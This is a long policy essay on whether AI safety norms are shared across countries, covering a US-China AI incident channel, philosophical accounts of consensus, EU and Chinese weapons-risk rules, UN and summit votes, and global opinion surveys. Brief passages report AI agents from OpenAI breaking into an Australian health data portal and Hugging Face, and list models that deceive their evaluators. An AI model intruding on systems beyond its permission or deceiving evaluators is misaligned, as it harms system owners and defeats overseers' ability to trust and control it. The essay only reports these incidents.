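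The burden is not quite equal, though. OpenAI's agents broke into an Australian government health data portal as well as Hugging Face. As long as American companies run more of the most advanced agents, they may have more accidents to report, and a warning can reveal what a secret model can do. Reporting might therefore burden the leader more than the follower, the opposite of the pattern with pacing. Paul Triolo, a specialist on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that whether the channel lasts would depend on how it protects sensitive information.

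Countries can all gain from reporting AI incidents and still disagree about what to report. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted by The Straits Times, asks whether an "incident" would include a stolen model, an intrusion that used AI or a market crash. If it included stolen models, most complaints would probably come from the United States, because its companies own most of the leading closed models. China might prefer a definition limited to accidents. Both countries would be better off with either definition than with none, but whichever they chose would favour one of them.

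Analysts have suggested narrower starting points. Triolo thinks a likely trigger would be an AI agent that gains unauthorised access to websites or other systems in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution would begin with serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, separates accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks using AI. The distinction is useful because a government has good reason to warn a rival about an accident but almost no reason to warn of an attack it ordered.

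Before either government can warn the other of an AI incident, its own companies have to tell it what happened. Triolo says both countries would need domestic rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents, and then an agreed threshold for passing those reports on. Gong likewise wants the two sides to align their definitions of AI accidents and decide which ones they must report. Until they do, they have only agreed to work out the channel's terms later.

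The September deal is decent evidence that the two governments see a common danger. They are rivals, they disagree about much else, and China had shown little interest in the subject two years earlier.

The talks are weaker evidence that either government accepts a duty. They were part of trade negotiations that also covered tariff cuts and the extension of a trade truce. One side may have agreed to discuss AI partly to get something else, much as Latin American governments respected asylum when it suited them. Chan suggests that Trump's confidence in America's lead made it easier for him to approve the talks. If so, he might stop supporting them if America lost that lead. Chris McGuire, a former official of the US National Security Council, thinks the limited results of the September summit may be close to the most that the relationship allows.

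An agreement between two countries also cannot make a norm universal. Australia had an OpenAI agent in its health data but has no place on the channel. A third country would have reason to accept a norm of prompt warning if it received warnings too, but much less reason to accept a private channel where two powers discuss accidents in its hospitals.

Agreement on incidents does not carry over to pacing either. Warnings are easy to give and mostly self-enforcing, while a slowdown would be a heavy burden and give each side a reason to cheat. In Caixin, Gilad Abiri proposes that the next subject be what developers must do before they release a system, which falls somewhere between the two. That would show more about how far the shared interest extends, because both governments would have to place burdens on their own companies. The incident channel will provide a similar test the first time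 a government has an embarrassing accident that it could probably keep quiet.

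## When countries agree on a principle but not on its application

Brian Tse, head of the research group Concordia AI, told the Singaporean news outlet CNA that Chinese and American experts largely agree about the risks of AI but differ over how to frame them and which to prioritize. Two governments in that position can sign the same statement about dangerous AI and then make opposite decisions about the same model, so whether they have agreed depends on what the agreement is meant to achieve.

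### Four accounts of agreement

The idea of an overlapping consensus comes from the philosopher John Rawls. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), he asked how citizens of a democracy could share principles of justice while disagreeing about religion and ethics. He answered that they can all accept the same principles, each for moral reasons drawn from their own outlook. Rawls contrasted this with a *modus vivendi*, a truce that lasts only as long as the balance of power behind it. Catholics and Protestants in sixteenth-century Europe had such a truce where neither was strong enough to suppress the other. In an overlapping consensus, a group that became dominant would still keep to the principles.

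Rawls's *The Law of Peoples* (1999) proposes a list of human rights for relations between societies that some undemocratic societies could also accept. The list is much shorter than a democracy's own list of rights, because Rawls did not expect the whole world to share a democracy's principles of justice.

Charles Taylor, in *Conditions of an Unforced Consensus on Human Rights* (1999), distinguishes a norm of conduct from the reasons for it and the law that enforces it. Countries can share the norm and differ on the rest. A Thai Buddhist might condemn cruelty because of the duty of non-violence, without using the Western idea that each person holds rights against the state. Taylor thinks such an agreement stays fragile until the parties learn why the others hold the norm, because they will need that understanding when a new dispute comes up.

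In *Thick and Thin* (1994), Michael Walzer recalls watching marchers in Prague in 1989 who carried signs reading "Truth" and "Justice". Foreigners knew at once that the marchers wanted an end to arbitrary arrests, government lies and privileges for the party elite. But agreeing with the signs did not commit anyone to a particular way of paying for health care. Walzer calls the morality that outsiders recognise "thin" and the detailed morality of a particular society "thick". He argues that societies have thick moralities from the start and discover in a crisis that these overlap, rather than building them on a thin foundation.

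In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein observes that judges often agree on the result of a case without agreeing on a theory that explains it. People can likewise support protecting an endangered species because God made it, because it may yield a medicine or because they like to look at it. He also describes the reverse, in which people accept an abstract principle but disagree about particular cases. Constitutions contain many such principles. Almost everyone supports equality before the law, for example, but not everyone thinks it permits affirmative action.

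Suppose two governments forbid AI companies to help anyone build a nerve agent, and each does so only because it fears that the other would retaliate. Rawls would call this a truce. Taylor would also want each government to believe the ban is right. Walzer would expect the governments to recognise each other's horror at a gas attack, but not to write the same regulations. Sunstein would care most about whether they stop the same models. If they stopped different ones, they would lack the agreement on particular cases that he describes, however sincerely both believed in the ban.

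### Whether a thin consensus decides anything

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), Iason Gabriel argues that AI developers need to find fair principles that people with different beliefs can endorse, rather than the true moral theory. One way to find such principles is to look for a global overlapping consensus. Gabriel considers human rights the most promising candidate because people have defended them from within several traditions of thought. Gabriel also considers asking what principles people would choose if they did not know their own place in society, and combining people's views by voting.

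The usual objection is that a principle general enough for everyone to accept is too vague to decide particular cases. For example, "AI should respect human dignity" rules out few products that anyone wants to sell. Once the principle is detailed enough to rule out a particular product, some signatories will withdraw.

This objection is too strong, because a thin principle still settles extreme cases, such as a company that knowingly coaches a terrorist. It can also change who has to justify themselves, because a government that has endorsed a ban on torture cannot answer a complaint by saying that torture is its own affair. But the objection holds for most decisions regulators face, since few of them concern extreme cases. A declaration that settles only extreme cases is poor evidence that its signatories would regulate AI alike.

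### How the application test works

The application test looks for agreement in decisions instead of in wording. Carrying it out takes four steps:

1. Collect concrete cases under the shared norm, including several that are close to the line.
2. Give every party the same facts, and let each decide alone and write down its reasons.
3. Compare the decisions, counting the cases that each party would forbid separately from those it would allow.
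4. Where the parties disagree, change one fact at a time until they agree.

The separate count matters because most cases are easy. Suppose two regulators review the same 100 models. Both approve 90 of them, and each blocks five that the other approves. They agree 90 per cent of the time but never block the same model. A statistical measure called Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement with the agreement expected by chance. Each regulator approves 95 per cent of models, so by chance they would agree in 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 90.5 per cent of cases. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.905) ÷ (1 − 0.905), or about −0.05, which means they agree slightly less often than they would by chance.

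If regulators who disagree about how to apply a principle come to agree once they have the same test result, they were disagreeing about facts. If they still disagree, they may be interpreting a word differently or accepting different amounts of risk for the same benefit. Only the difference in accepted risk is clearly a difference in values.

Reviewers within one country also disagree, so the test needs a baseline. If two American reviewers disagree about as often as an American and a Chinese reviewer do, nationality explains little, and the norm is probably just vague. I know of no better way to avoid mistaking bad drafting for a cultural conflict, and it requires only a second reviewer from each country.

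### The dispute over universal human rights

In 1947, while a United Nations commission was drafting the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, the American Anthropological Association sent it a statement written largely by Melville Herskovits. The association asked how a declaration could apply to everyone if it contained only the values of Western Europe and America. It held that standards and values are relative to the culture they come from.

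The American Anthropological Association's 1947 Statement on Human Rights allowed that people might draw on their own underlying cultural values to restrain a government that conquered its neighbours or denied its citizens a say. The anthropologist Julian Steward replied in 1948 that this looked like a loophole for condemning Nazi Germany. In 1999 the association changed its position and adopted a declaration supporting human rights.

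The drafters had done something close to what Taylor later recommended. Peng Chun Chang, the Chinese delegate, helped keep references to God and nature out of the first article, so that nobody had to accept another tradition's reasons. Forty-eight states voted for the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in December 1948, none voted against it, and eight abstained, including the Soviet Union, Saudi Arabia and South Africa.

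The argument returned in 1993, when Asian governments meeting in Bangkok accepted that human rights are universal but wanted national and regional particularities and different historical, cultural and religious backgrounds taken into account. In June, 171 states adopted the Vienna Declaration by consensus. It repeats the Bangkok language about particularities almost word for word, then adds in the same sentence that every state has a duty to protect all human rights whatever its political, economic and cultural system. Each side could therefore cite part of that sentence to support its position.

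In 1993 the Singaporean diplomat Bilahari Kausikan wrote that nobody claims torture as part of their cultural heritage, but that the core of truly universal rights was smaller than many in the West pretended. The next year, a Singapore court sentenced Michael Fay, an American teenager, to six strokes of the cane for vandalism. President Clinton protested that the penalty was excessive, and Singapore reduced it to four strokes but carried it out. Human rights groups and Singapore's government both reject cruelty, but the groups regard caning as cruel punishment and the government regards it as an ordinary deterrent.

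The European Court of Human Rights lets countries apply some shared principles differently. In *Handyside v United Kingdom* (1976), it considered Britain's seizure of a schoolbook that gave frank advice about sex and circulated freely in several other European countries. The court found no common European view of morals and let the British decision stand. It calls this latitude a margin of appreciation and allows none for torture. A shared AI norm could work similarly, with room for local judgement on offensive content and little or none on weapons, but somebody would have to decide which issues allow local judgement, and AI safety has no court to do that.

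### What comparisons of documents can show

Researchers compare documents more often than decisions. The best-known example, now mainly of historical interest, is *The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines* (2019) by Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena. They found 84 guidelines from governments, companies and other organisations, and coded the text of each for ethical principles.

| Principle | Guidelines that mention it, out of 84 |
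|---|---|
| Transparency | 73 |
| Justice and fairness | 68 |
| Non-maleficence (avoiding harm) | 60 |
| Responsibility | 60 |
| Privacy | 47 |

No principle appeared in all 84 AI ethics guidelines that Jobin and colleagues reviewed. The sample was also lopsided, because the United States and Britain produced more than a third of the documents and the researchers searched in five European languages. The guidelines agreed on little beyond the wording of the principles since, as Jobin and colleagues warned, they differed over what the principles meant, why they mattered, whom they applied to and how to carry them out.

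*Interoperability in AI Safety Governance* (Chin, Raho and colleagues, 2025), a United Nations University study, examines a smaller sample in more depth. It compares China, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom in three fields: self-driving vehicles, education and cross-border data transfers. For each country it covers seven topics, including regulators, binding measures, technical standards, main risks and ethical principles. Comparing binding measures brings the study closer to actual decisions. But none of the three fields is about weapons or frontier models, so agreement in them would not carry over to those areas. SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, funded the work, and the Chinese research team came from CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank.

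Chin and colleagues don't think a common vocabulary is enough, because words such as "privacy" and "security" have no universally accepted definition. They suggest that developers disclose how a system works and what it is for, and that each institution then check the system against its own principles. They think this is most useful when nobody can tell whether two ethical standards really differ. This is nearly the same as the application test, except that each party assesses a real product instead of a prepared case.

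Counting shared words can also make copying look like agreement. Companies that adopted METR's template, *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), would all define weapons risks almost word for word as the EU code does. A count gives a passing mention the same weight as a binding duty, and it doesn't show which principle takes priority when two conflict.

### One Chinese word for safety and security

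Translation adds another problem. English speakers usually use "safety" for protection from accidents and "security" for protection from attackers, but the Chinese word *anquan* (安全) covers both. On the cover of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), it appears as "Safety" in the title and as part of "Cybersecurity" in the committee's name. The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology: Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025) uses both translations in its English title.

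The Chinese word *anquan* covers both safety and security, which affects what counts as an AI risk. TC260's list of inherent *anquan* risks includes models that invent facts, models that deceive their evaluators, and countries that use export controls to cut off supplies of chips and software. An American reader would call the second a safety problem but might see the third as a description of US policy. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a Korean commentary, concludes that the two governments use the same word for different threats, with Washington meaning technology that escapes human control and Beijing meaning technology that escapes the order of state and society.

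The contrast is real but exaggerated. OhmyNews compares proposals in Congress about the most powerful models with a Chinese document about AI in general, which would be broader in any country. The EU's code also calls for developers to consider public mental health, the environment and democratic processes. Using a single word for safety and security doesn't prove much about Chinese thinking either, because German *Sicherheit* and Spanish *seguridad* also mean both.

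Coding documents by underlying value instead of by word does not remove the difficulty. Psychologists often use Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values, which sorts values into ten types, such as achievement, tradition and universalism. This can identify a shared concern that two texts express differently. But Schwartz's "security" type covers the safety, harmony and stability of society as well as of the individual, so a rule against making pathogens and a rule against political unrest could both be coded as security. Jobin and colleagues' category of non-maleficence likewise combined safety with security, so a comparison has to examine the individual clauses.

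### The ban on helping to build mass-casualty weapons

The ban on helping to build weapons of mass destruction supports the view that AI safety standards can reflect shared interests. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026) observes that almost no government disputes the danger of AI helping terrorists with biological or chemical weapons. The UN Security Council had already adopted the underlying principle in Resolution 1540 (2004), which required every state to deny support to non-state groups seeking nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or the means to deliver them.

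The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's code of practice, names chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks and accidents as one of four risks that every signatory must assess. This risk includes "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors" and significantly increasing the harm they could do. Signatories must run state-of-the-art evaluations, such as studies of how much a model helps people with a task, and estimate the probability and severity of harm. They may go ahead only if they find the risk acceptable. Otherwise they must take measures such as restricting or withdrawing the model, and must add safeguards and reassess the risk.

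The developer, however, decides what counts as "acceptable". The European Commission requires measurable tiers based on what a model can do, with at least one tier that the model has not yet reached and a margin for error, but it leaves developers to define the tiers. Two signatories could therefore follow the code, test identical models and get identical results, yet reach different decisions.

Company frameworks show how this happens. In its Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*

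Google DeepMind works out the main routes by which a model could lead to severe harm, then sets its threshold at the smallest set of abilities a model would need. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* also works backwards from catastrophic outcomes. But Meta's domain is "Chemical & Biological", while Google DeepMind also covers radiological and nuclear threats. Both companies are American, so their country's values can't explain the difference.

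The Chinese text, Framework 2.0, which TC260 issued in September 2025, focuses on access to dangerous knowledge. In a passage quoted in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025), it warns of losing control over "knowledge and capabilities of nuclear, biological, chemical, and missile weapons", which extremists might obtain through models that retrieve documents. According to China Daily, the drafters explain that developers often train models on broad datasets that may contain basic information about such weapons. One remedy they propose is to keep sensitive material on these weapons out of the training data.

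| | EU code | China's Framework 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | A level of ability that the developer sets | A general risk grade, based on a system's intelligence, use and scale |
| Evidence | Evaluations of the model and an estimate of the risk | For the data remedy, what the training data contain |
| Duty | Do not proceed until the risk is acceptable | Exclude sensitive data, as guidance |

The difference in legal force is smaller than the table suggests. The EU code is also voluntary, although the AI Act behind it is binding. The Chinese framework is guidance, but regulators can measure companies against the current edition, according to an interview with the law scholar Wen Yuheng (陈, 2026, *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！*). Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn such guidance into binding standards much faster than the United States would. They also point out that control of political content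 has driven China's binding AI rules so far, and that weapons are one of nearly thirty risks in the 2025 framework.

Five invented cases show where the two texts would lead a regulator who followed them closely.

| Case | EU code | China's Framework 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| A model has read detailed research on pathogens, but tests show it helps novices no more than a library does | Probably acceptable | The developer should have excluded the data |
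| A model trained on filtered data works out a nerve agent from general chemistry | Stop if it reaches the developer's tier | The warning applies, but the data remedy has failed |
| A model finds weapons instructions through a search tool | Counts as a risk | Counts as a risk |
| A model helps to design a missile with a conventional warhead | Not one of the four named risks, though a developer might add it | Named |
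| A model helps to build a dirty bomb, which spreads radioactive material | Named | Not named, unless "nuclear" includes it |

The texts clearly agree only on the search tool, but most of the disagreements are weak evidence of different values. Neither Beijing nor Brussels wants terrorists to have dirty bombs or missiles, and drafters could close the gaps on both weapons by adding a word. In the nerve agent case, the disagreement is over whether filtering the data is enough to remove the ability, a technical question that experiments can answer.

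The pathogen case is harder because removing the research might prevent a future attack but might also make the model worse at designing vaccines. The European Commission encourages developers to reduce biological risks without unduly reducing a model's medical usefulness. A government that feared terrorism more, or expected less from AI in medicine, could reasonably prefer to exclude the data. Two parties could agree on the facts and the principle but still disagree about whether to exclude the data, because they weigh a possible cure against a possible attack differently.

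Governments have shown some interest in a common rule. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in May 2026 that Washington and Beijing would set up a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists, GCSP reports. A Chinese expert body close to the country's internet regulator has proposed joint restrictions on AI in nuclear, biological, chemical and missile-related fields, according to *AI Safety in China #24*. Neither proposal specifies which models it would cover.

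Testing whether two governments apply a shared principle in the same way is difficult because the most informative test cases are themselves dangerous. A government that published its test questions about nerve agents would reveal what someone needs to learn to make them, and it would be unlikely to share those questions with a rival. But each government could secretly run its own tests on the same openly downloadable models and share only which models it judged dangerous. If both identified the same models, that would be better evidence of a shared norm than another joint statement. If they didn't, they would at least know which models they disagreed about.

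## Whether governments or their people decide what is shared

A government and its people can want different rules for AI. In 2025 Gallup asked American adults whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if they slowed AI development. Eighty per cent said it should, and 9 per cent preferred faster development with fewer rules. A few months later the Trump administration published its action plan, which promised to remove regulation that might hold AI back. If every other government adopted the rules most Americans wanted, it would be unclear whether the United States shared them.

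The reverse can happen too. Governments may all sign a rule that their citizens have never heard of, or would reject if they had.

### Whose agreement counts

Diplomats normally treat a government's position as its country's position, for good reason. Only a government can sign a treaty, make companies obey it and answer to other governments when they don't. It can also study secret evidence and trade a concession on chips for one on testing, which people answering a questionnaire cannot do.

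China and the United States both appeal to state consent, but for opposite purposes. In September 2026 Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called for a global framework built on "broad-based consensus", with the United Nations in the main role, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026). Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, with a group of experts convened by China's World Internet Conference, had proposed a similar UN-centred system in *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025). The United States has invoked its sovereignty to keep UN bodies out of AI.

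State consent carries less weight when a government does not represent its people. The philosopher Allen Buchanan raised this objection to international law in general in *Justice, Legitimacy, and Self-Determination* (2004). Governments had more or less conceded the point in 1948, since Article 21 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights makes the will of the people the basis of a government's authority. Counting states also gives odd results, since Nauru, with about 12,000 people, has the same vote in the UN General Assembly as India.

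Surveys of the public avoid some of the problems with relying on governments' positions. A government may endorse a standard to win a trade deal, an incentive survey respondents don't have. A norm with wide public support should also survive a change of government better than one that only the current ministers favor. However, the public can't negotiate a standard, and survey answers aren't binding. A majority may also support a rule that burdens only people in other countries.

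Most people have never had to think about when a developer should withhold a model, so their first answer may change once they discuss it. The political scientist James Fishkin's deliberative polls try to fix this by giving a random sample of people balanced information and time to discuss it before asking them again. This helps when people are uninformed, but not when they are afraid to answer honestly. Where criticising the government is dangerous, people may repeat its position, which would make neither its signature nor their answers good evidence of what they think.

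A vote of governments or a poll of the public can be evidence that a norm is universal, but neither can make it universal, because that depends on the parties' reasons. Agreement among governments alone shows that states are prepared to deal with one another on those terms, while agreement only among their people shows a demand that nobody has yet agreed to meet. Agreement among both is much better evidence, provided that the public could have said no.

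### What governments signed at the summits

Governments have held four large AI summits since 2023, and the three powers most involved in the argument over safety have not signed consistently.

| Summit text | Endorsed by | United States | China | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul ministerial statement, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Yes | No | Yes |
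| Paris statement, February 2025 | More than 60 signatories | No | Yes | No |
| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | 88 countries and organisations at first | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The Seoul ministerial statement is separate from the declaration used to define Fort's first group. The New Delhi total later rose, to 91 according to the Indian information portal Vikaspedia. ThePrint (2026) lists Russia, Saudi Arabia, Japan and Brazil among the signatories.

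The number of signatories more than tripled in the two years or so between the Bletchley Declaration and the New Delhi Declaration, but the later text asked less of the governments that signed it. The Bletchley Declaration warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. The New Delhi Declaration calls for secure and trustworthy AI but contains no concrete commitments, as Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) points out. Fortune (2026) describes its principles as inclusive, human-centric development.

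Refusals to sign are no easier to interpret. The United States and Britain both declined to sign the Paris summit's statement. Vice-President JD Vance used the summit to warn against excessive regulation, but Britain was not objecting to safety rules. Its government complained that the statement did too little on national security and lacked practical detail on global governance.

A signature shows that a government saw no great harm in being associated with a text, and it gives critics something to quote later. It would show that the government accepts a duty only if the text contained one.

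### Three decisions at the United Nations

Governments' votes on AI at the UN have depended on much besides their views of the text. Votes should otherwise be more informative, because governments have to take a position on the same words on the same day.

In August 2025, UN members adopted without a vote the resolution creating the scientific panel on AI and the yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance, according to the record of the General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). The United States was willing to stand alone that day. According to the United Nations, it cast the only vote against a text, passed by 114 to 1, on cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics.

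Six months later, the United States demanded a recorded vote on the panel's 40 members. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* records 117 votes in favour, two against (the United States and Paraguay) and two abstentions. The American delegate called the panel and the dialogue a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate. Either American silence in August was not an endorsement, or the administration had since changed its mind.

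The Egyptian newspaper Al-Shorouk reports that the American delegate said Washington would support "like-minded" nations in developing AI according to shared values, and would not hand authority to international bodies that authoritarian governments might influence. But most of America's allies in Europe and Asia, the obvious candidates for a like-minded group, voted for the panel alongside Russia and China.

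Ukraine abstained, although it supported the panel and joined an EU statement welcoming it. It objected only to one member, a Russian nominee whom it accused of close ties to Russian state institutions, including a state-owned bank. A government can therefore abstain while fully accepting the norm. Another 72 of the 193 member states recorded no vote, which doesn't indicate their views either way.

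The third decision came in late November 2026, when the General Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic questions, voted 79 to 57 to approve a Russian draft supporting the same panel and dialogue. Belarus, Burkina Faso, Nicaragua and North Korea co-sponsored it. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), which relies on a UN press release, reports 47 abstentions, though Russian outlets report 42. Brazil, China and India voted in favour, according to the Russian site 72news, and the United States and the EU objected.

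The EU welcomed the panel in February but in November objected to a text supporting it, probably because of what Russia had added and because Russia had proposed it. The draft leaves out military AI, calls for developing countries to have wider access to the technology and opposes letting a few companies and states monopolise it. CNews reports that the passages on sharing technology met particular resistance, but its account comes from a Russian diplomat, who also accused Western governments of hiding their position behind "tricks". The draft also says that states must respect human rights throughout an AI system's life, and the EU could hardly oppose that sentence alone. The full General Assembly is due to vote on the draft in December.

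A government's recorded vote reflects its view of the whole text and of the text's sponsor. Comparing governments' votes on several texts that contain the same norm, and reading the explanations they give afterwards, would better show what they think of that norm.

### Who joined China's organisation

China's World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) asks for more than a vote, because a country has to sign a founding agreement. The 29 founders did so in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, and Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) records eight more signatures at the end of the month. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) lists all 37:

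| Region | Members | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Asia | 16 | China, Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Malaysia, Vietnam, Iran |
| Africa | 13 | South Africa, Kenya, Ethiopia, Algeria, Senegal |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 5 | Brazil, Cuba, Venezuela |
| Europe | 3 | Belarus, Serbia, Georgia |

By November there were 38, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). China has since invited the European Commission, the Azerbaijani newspaper Zerkalo reports, and China's ambassador in Washington has invited the United States (UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico ahead of APEC summit*).

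A Chinese research centre estimates that WAICO's 37 members cover nearly half of the world's territory and population. China accounts for a large part of that population, and nobody consulted the people of the other member countries. The members include democracies such as Brazil and South Africa. Some members had also supported Western efforts before they joined. Indonesia and Kenya had signed the Seoul ministerial statement, which China did not sign, and Georgia joined the EU's statement on the UN panel five months before it joined WAICO.

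The organisation's priorities suggest why countries join. The first is building capacity through training, joint research and access to technology, and the second is matching countries that need AI with those that supply it. A poor country could sign for these benefits without having any view on how to test a frontier model. SESEC considers it an open question whether the organisation will be plural or will in practice spread Chinese-led standards. If it spreads them, the pressure test will apply to its members as it did to companies that follow EU rules to gain access to the market.

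For most members, even the legal commitment is incomplete. Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026) reports that in November China became the first country to ratify the agreement. The others had signed it but still had to approve it through their own procedures.

### What people choose in moral dilemmas

Researchers can also ask people in many countries about the same case directly, rather than through governments. The largest attempt is the Moral Machine, an online game about a self-driving car whose brakes have failed. The player sees two outcomes and picks who dies. The characters vary in number, species, age, sex, fitness, social status and whether they were crossing the road legally, and the car may have to swerve or sacrifice its passengers. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed about 40 million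 decisions from 233 countries and territories.

Three preferences stood out: sparing people over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The game varied the features at random, so the researchers could estimate each one's effect separately. Young characters were 49 percentage points more likely to be spared than old ones, which means that players choosing between the two would save the younger about three times in four.

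The strength of these preferences differed by region. Awad and colleagues sorted 130 countries into three clusters by the similarity of their answers. Players in the cluster that includes Japan, China and several Muslim countries had a much weaker preference for sparing the young. Players in the mostly Latin American cluster had a weaker preference than others for sparing people over pets.

Sacrificial dilemmas give a cleaner comparison. In *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries by 70,000 participants* (2020), Awad and colleagues used three versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five people:

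- Switch: a bystander can divert the trolley to a side track, where it will kill one person.
- Loop: the side track leads back to the five, and the trolley stops only because it hits the one person.
- Footbridge: the bystander can stop the trolley only by pushing a large man off a bridge in front of it.

On average, 81 per cent of people accepted the sacrifice in Switch, 72 per cent in Loop and 51 per cent in Footbridge. The order was the same in all 42 countries. The researchers think basic features of human thinking explain this order better than culture does. Acceptance varied a good deal between countries and was lower where it is hard to leave one's friends and find new ones. One possible reason is that refusing to sacrifice anyone makes a person look like a loyal companion.

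Countries that rank cases in the same order do agree on something, but that agreement does not produce a common rule. Suppose two countries rank the cases identically, but 60 per cent of people accept the push from the footbridge in the first and 45 per cent in the second. A majority vote would permit the push in the first country and forbid it in the second. Two publics could likewise agree on which of two AI models is more dangerous and disagree about whether to allow either.

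The public and the authorities also differ over the choices posed in the Moral Machine. In 2017 an ethics commission appointed by the German transport ministry ruled out choosing between victims by age or any other personal feature, and Germany put a similar rule into its law on autonomous driving in 2021. Players around the world preferred to save the young. Awad and colleagues warned that people may refuse to buy or accept cars that follow rules they dislike, but did not conclude that experts should defer to the public.

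The conflict may partly come from the design of the game, which did not let players say that age should make no difference. When the psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray offered that option in a 2020 study, most people chose to treat the characters equally. By that measure, the German rule looks much closer to public opinion. The Moral Machine's players were also volunteers, and those who filled in its questionnaire were mostly young, educated men. Its forty million decisions therefore give precise estimates of the players' views, but not necessarily of their countries' views.

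### What surveys ask about AI rules

Polling companies measure how people feel about AI more often than what they think of specific rules. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) covers 32 countries and finds excitement and nervousness almost equally common, often in the same person. Respondents in Asia and Latin America were more excited, while those in Europe and North America were more nervous. These results don't show which safety norms respondents would accept, because a nervous person might want stricter tests, fewer chatbots at work or less news about AI.

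The previous year's edition did ask about a rule. Ipsos' *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands* (2025) reports that 79 per cent of respondents agreed that companies should have to disclose their use of AI, and 40 per cent of all respondents agreed strongly. China requires labels on AI-generated content, and the EU's AI Act also imposes disclosure duties. Disclosure is therefore one of the few norms with evidence of support from both governments and publics. The survey question did not cover the details that regulators argue about, such as whether a shop must disclose that AI helped to write its price tags.

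For *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025), Nicole Gillespie and colleagues at the University of Melbourne surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries with the accounting firm KPMG. Seventy per cent thought AI needed regulation, and only 43 per cent thought existing laws and safeguards were adequate. These results show broad support for some kind of regulation, but China, the EU and California could all cite them to justify rather different laws.

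People also differ over who should make the rules. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) asked respondents in 25 countries whether they trusted four possible regulators of AI.

| Regulator | Median share who trust it |
|---|---|
| Their own country | 55% |
| European Union | 53% |
| United States | 37% |
| China | 27% |

Trust in one's own country varied widely around the medians, from 22 per cent in Greece to 89 per cent in India. Someone may therefore approve of a testing rule from their own government but reject the same rule from Beijing or Washington. A norm's origin clearly affects whether people accept it, even though it may be a poor guide to the norm's content.

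Pew did not survey people in China, so the table shows what people elsewhere think of Chinese regulation but not what people in China think of other jurisdictions' regulation.

### How far the answers can be trusted

Small differences in wording can change survey results. Pew found that 44 per cent of Americans trusted their country to regulate AI effectively. Stanford University's AI institute, HAI, reports a survey in which only 31 per cent trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly. That was the lowest share of any country surveyed. The average was 54 per cent, and Singapore's share was 81 per cent. "Country" may sound better than "government" to an American who dislikes the president. The samples differed too, so the wording may not explain the whole gap.

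Translation makes this worse. In a Chinese survey, high support for rules on AI *anquan* could reflect concern about accidents, hackers or public disorder.

Ipsos recruits its respondents mostly online. It warns that its respondents in countries such as India, Indonesia and South Africa are more urban, educated and affluent than the population. It also does not weight its global averages by population. The people missing from such samples are often those Okolo says AI safety research overlooks. People in a village without reliable internet may still have to deal with a bank or welfare office that uses AI.

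Fear of the authorities is harder to correct for. In a list experiment, researchers show half the respondents a list of harmless statements and the other half the same list plus one sensitive statement, and ask only how many they agree with. If the first group agrees with 2.0 statements on average and the second with 2.6, about 60 per cent must agree with the sensitive statement, but nobody has revealed their own answer. Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick used this method in *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?* (2024). Asked directly, over 90 per cent of respondents supported the Communist Party. In the list experiments, support fell to between 50 and 70 per cent, and the researchers regard even that as an upper limit.

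Questions about AI testing are less dangerous to answer than questions about the Party, so the distortion is probably smaller. It would grow if the question mentioned government policy or chatbot censorship. Researchers could use list experiments for these questions too, but they would need large samples and couldn't follow up on individual answers, which the method doesn't reveal.

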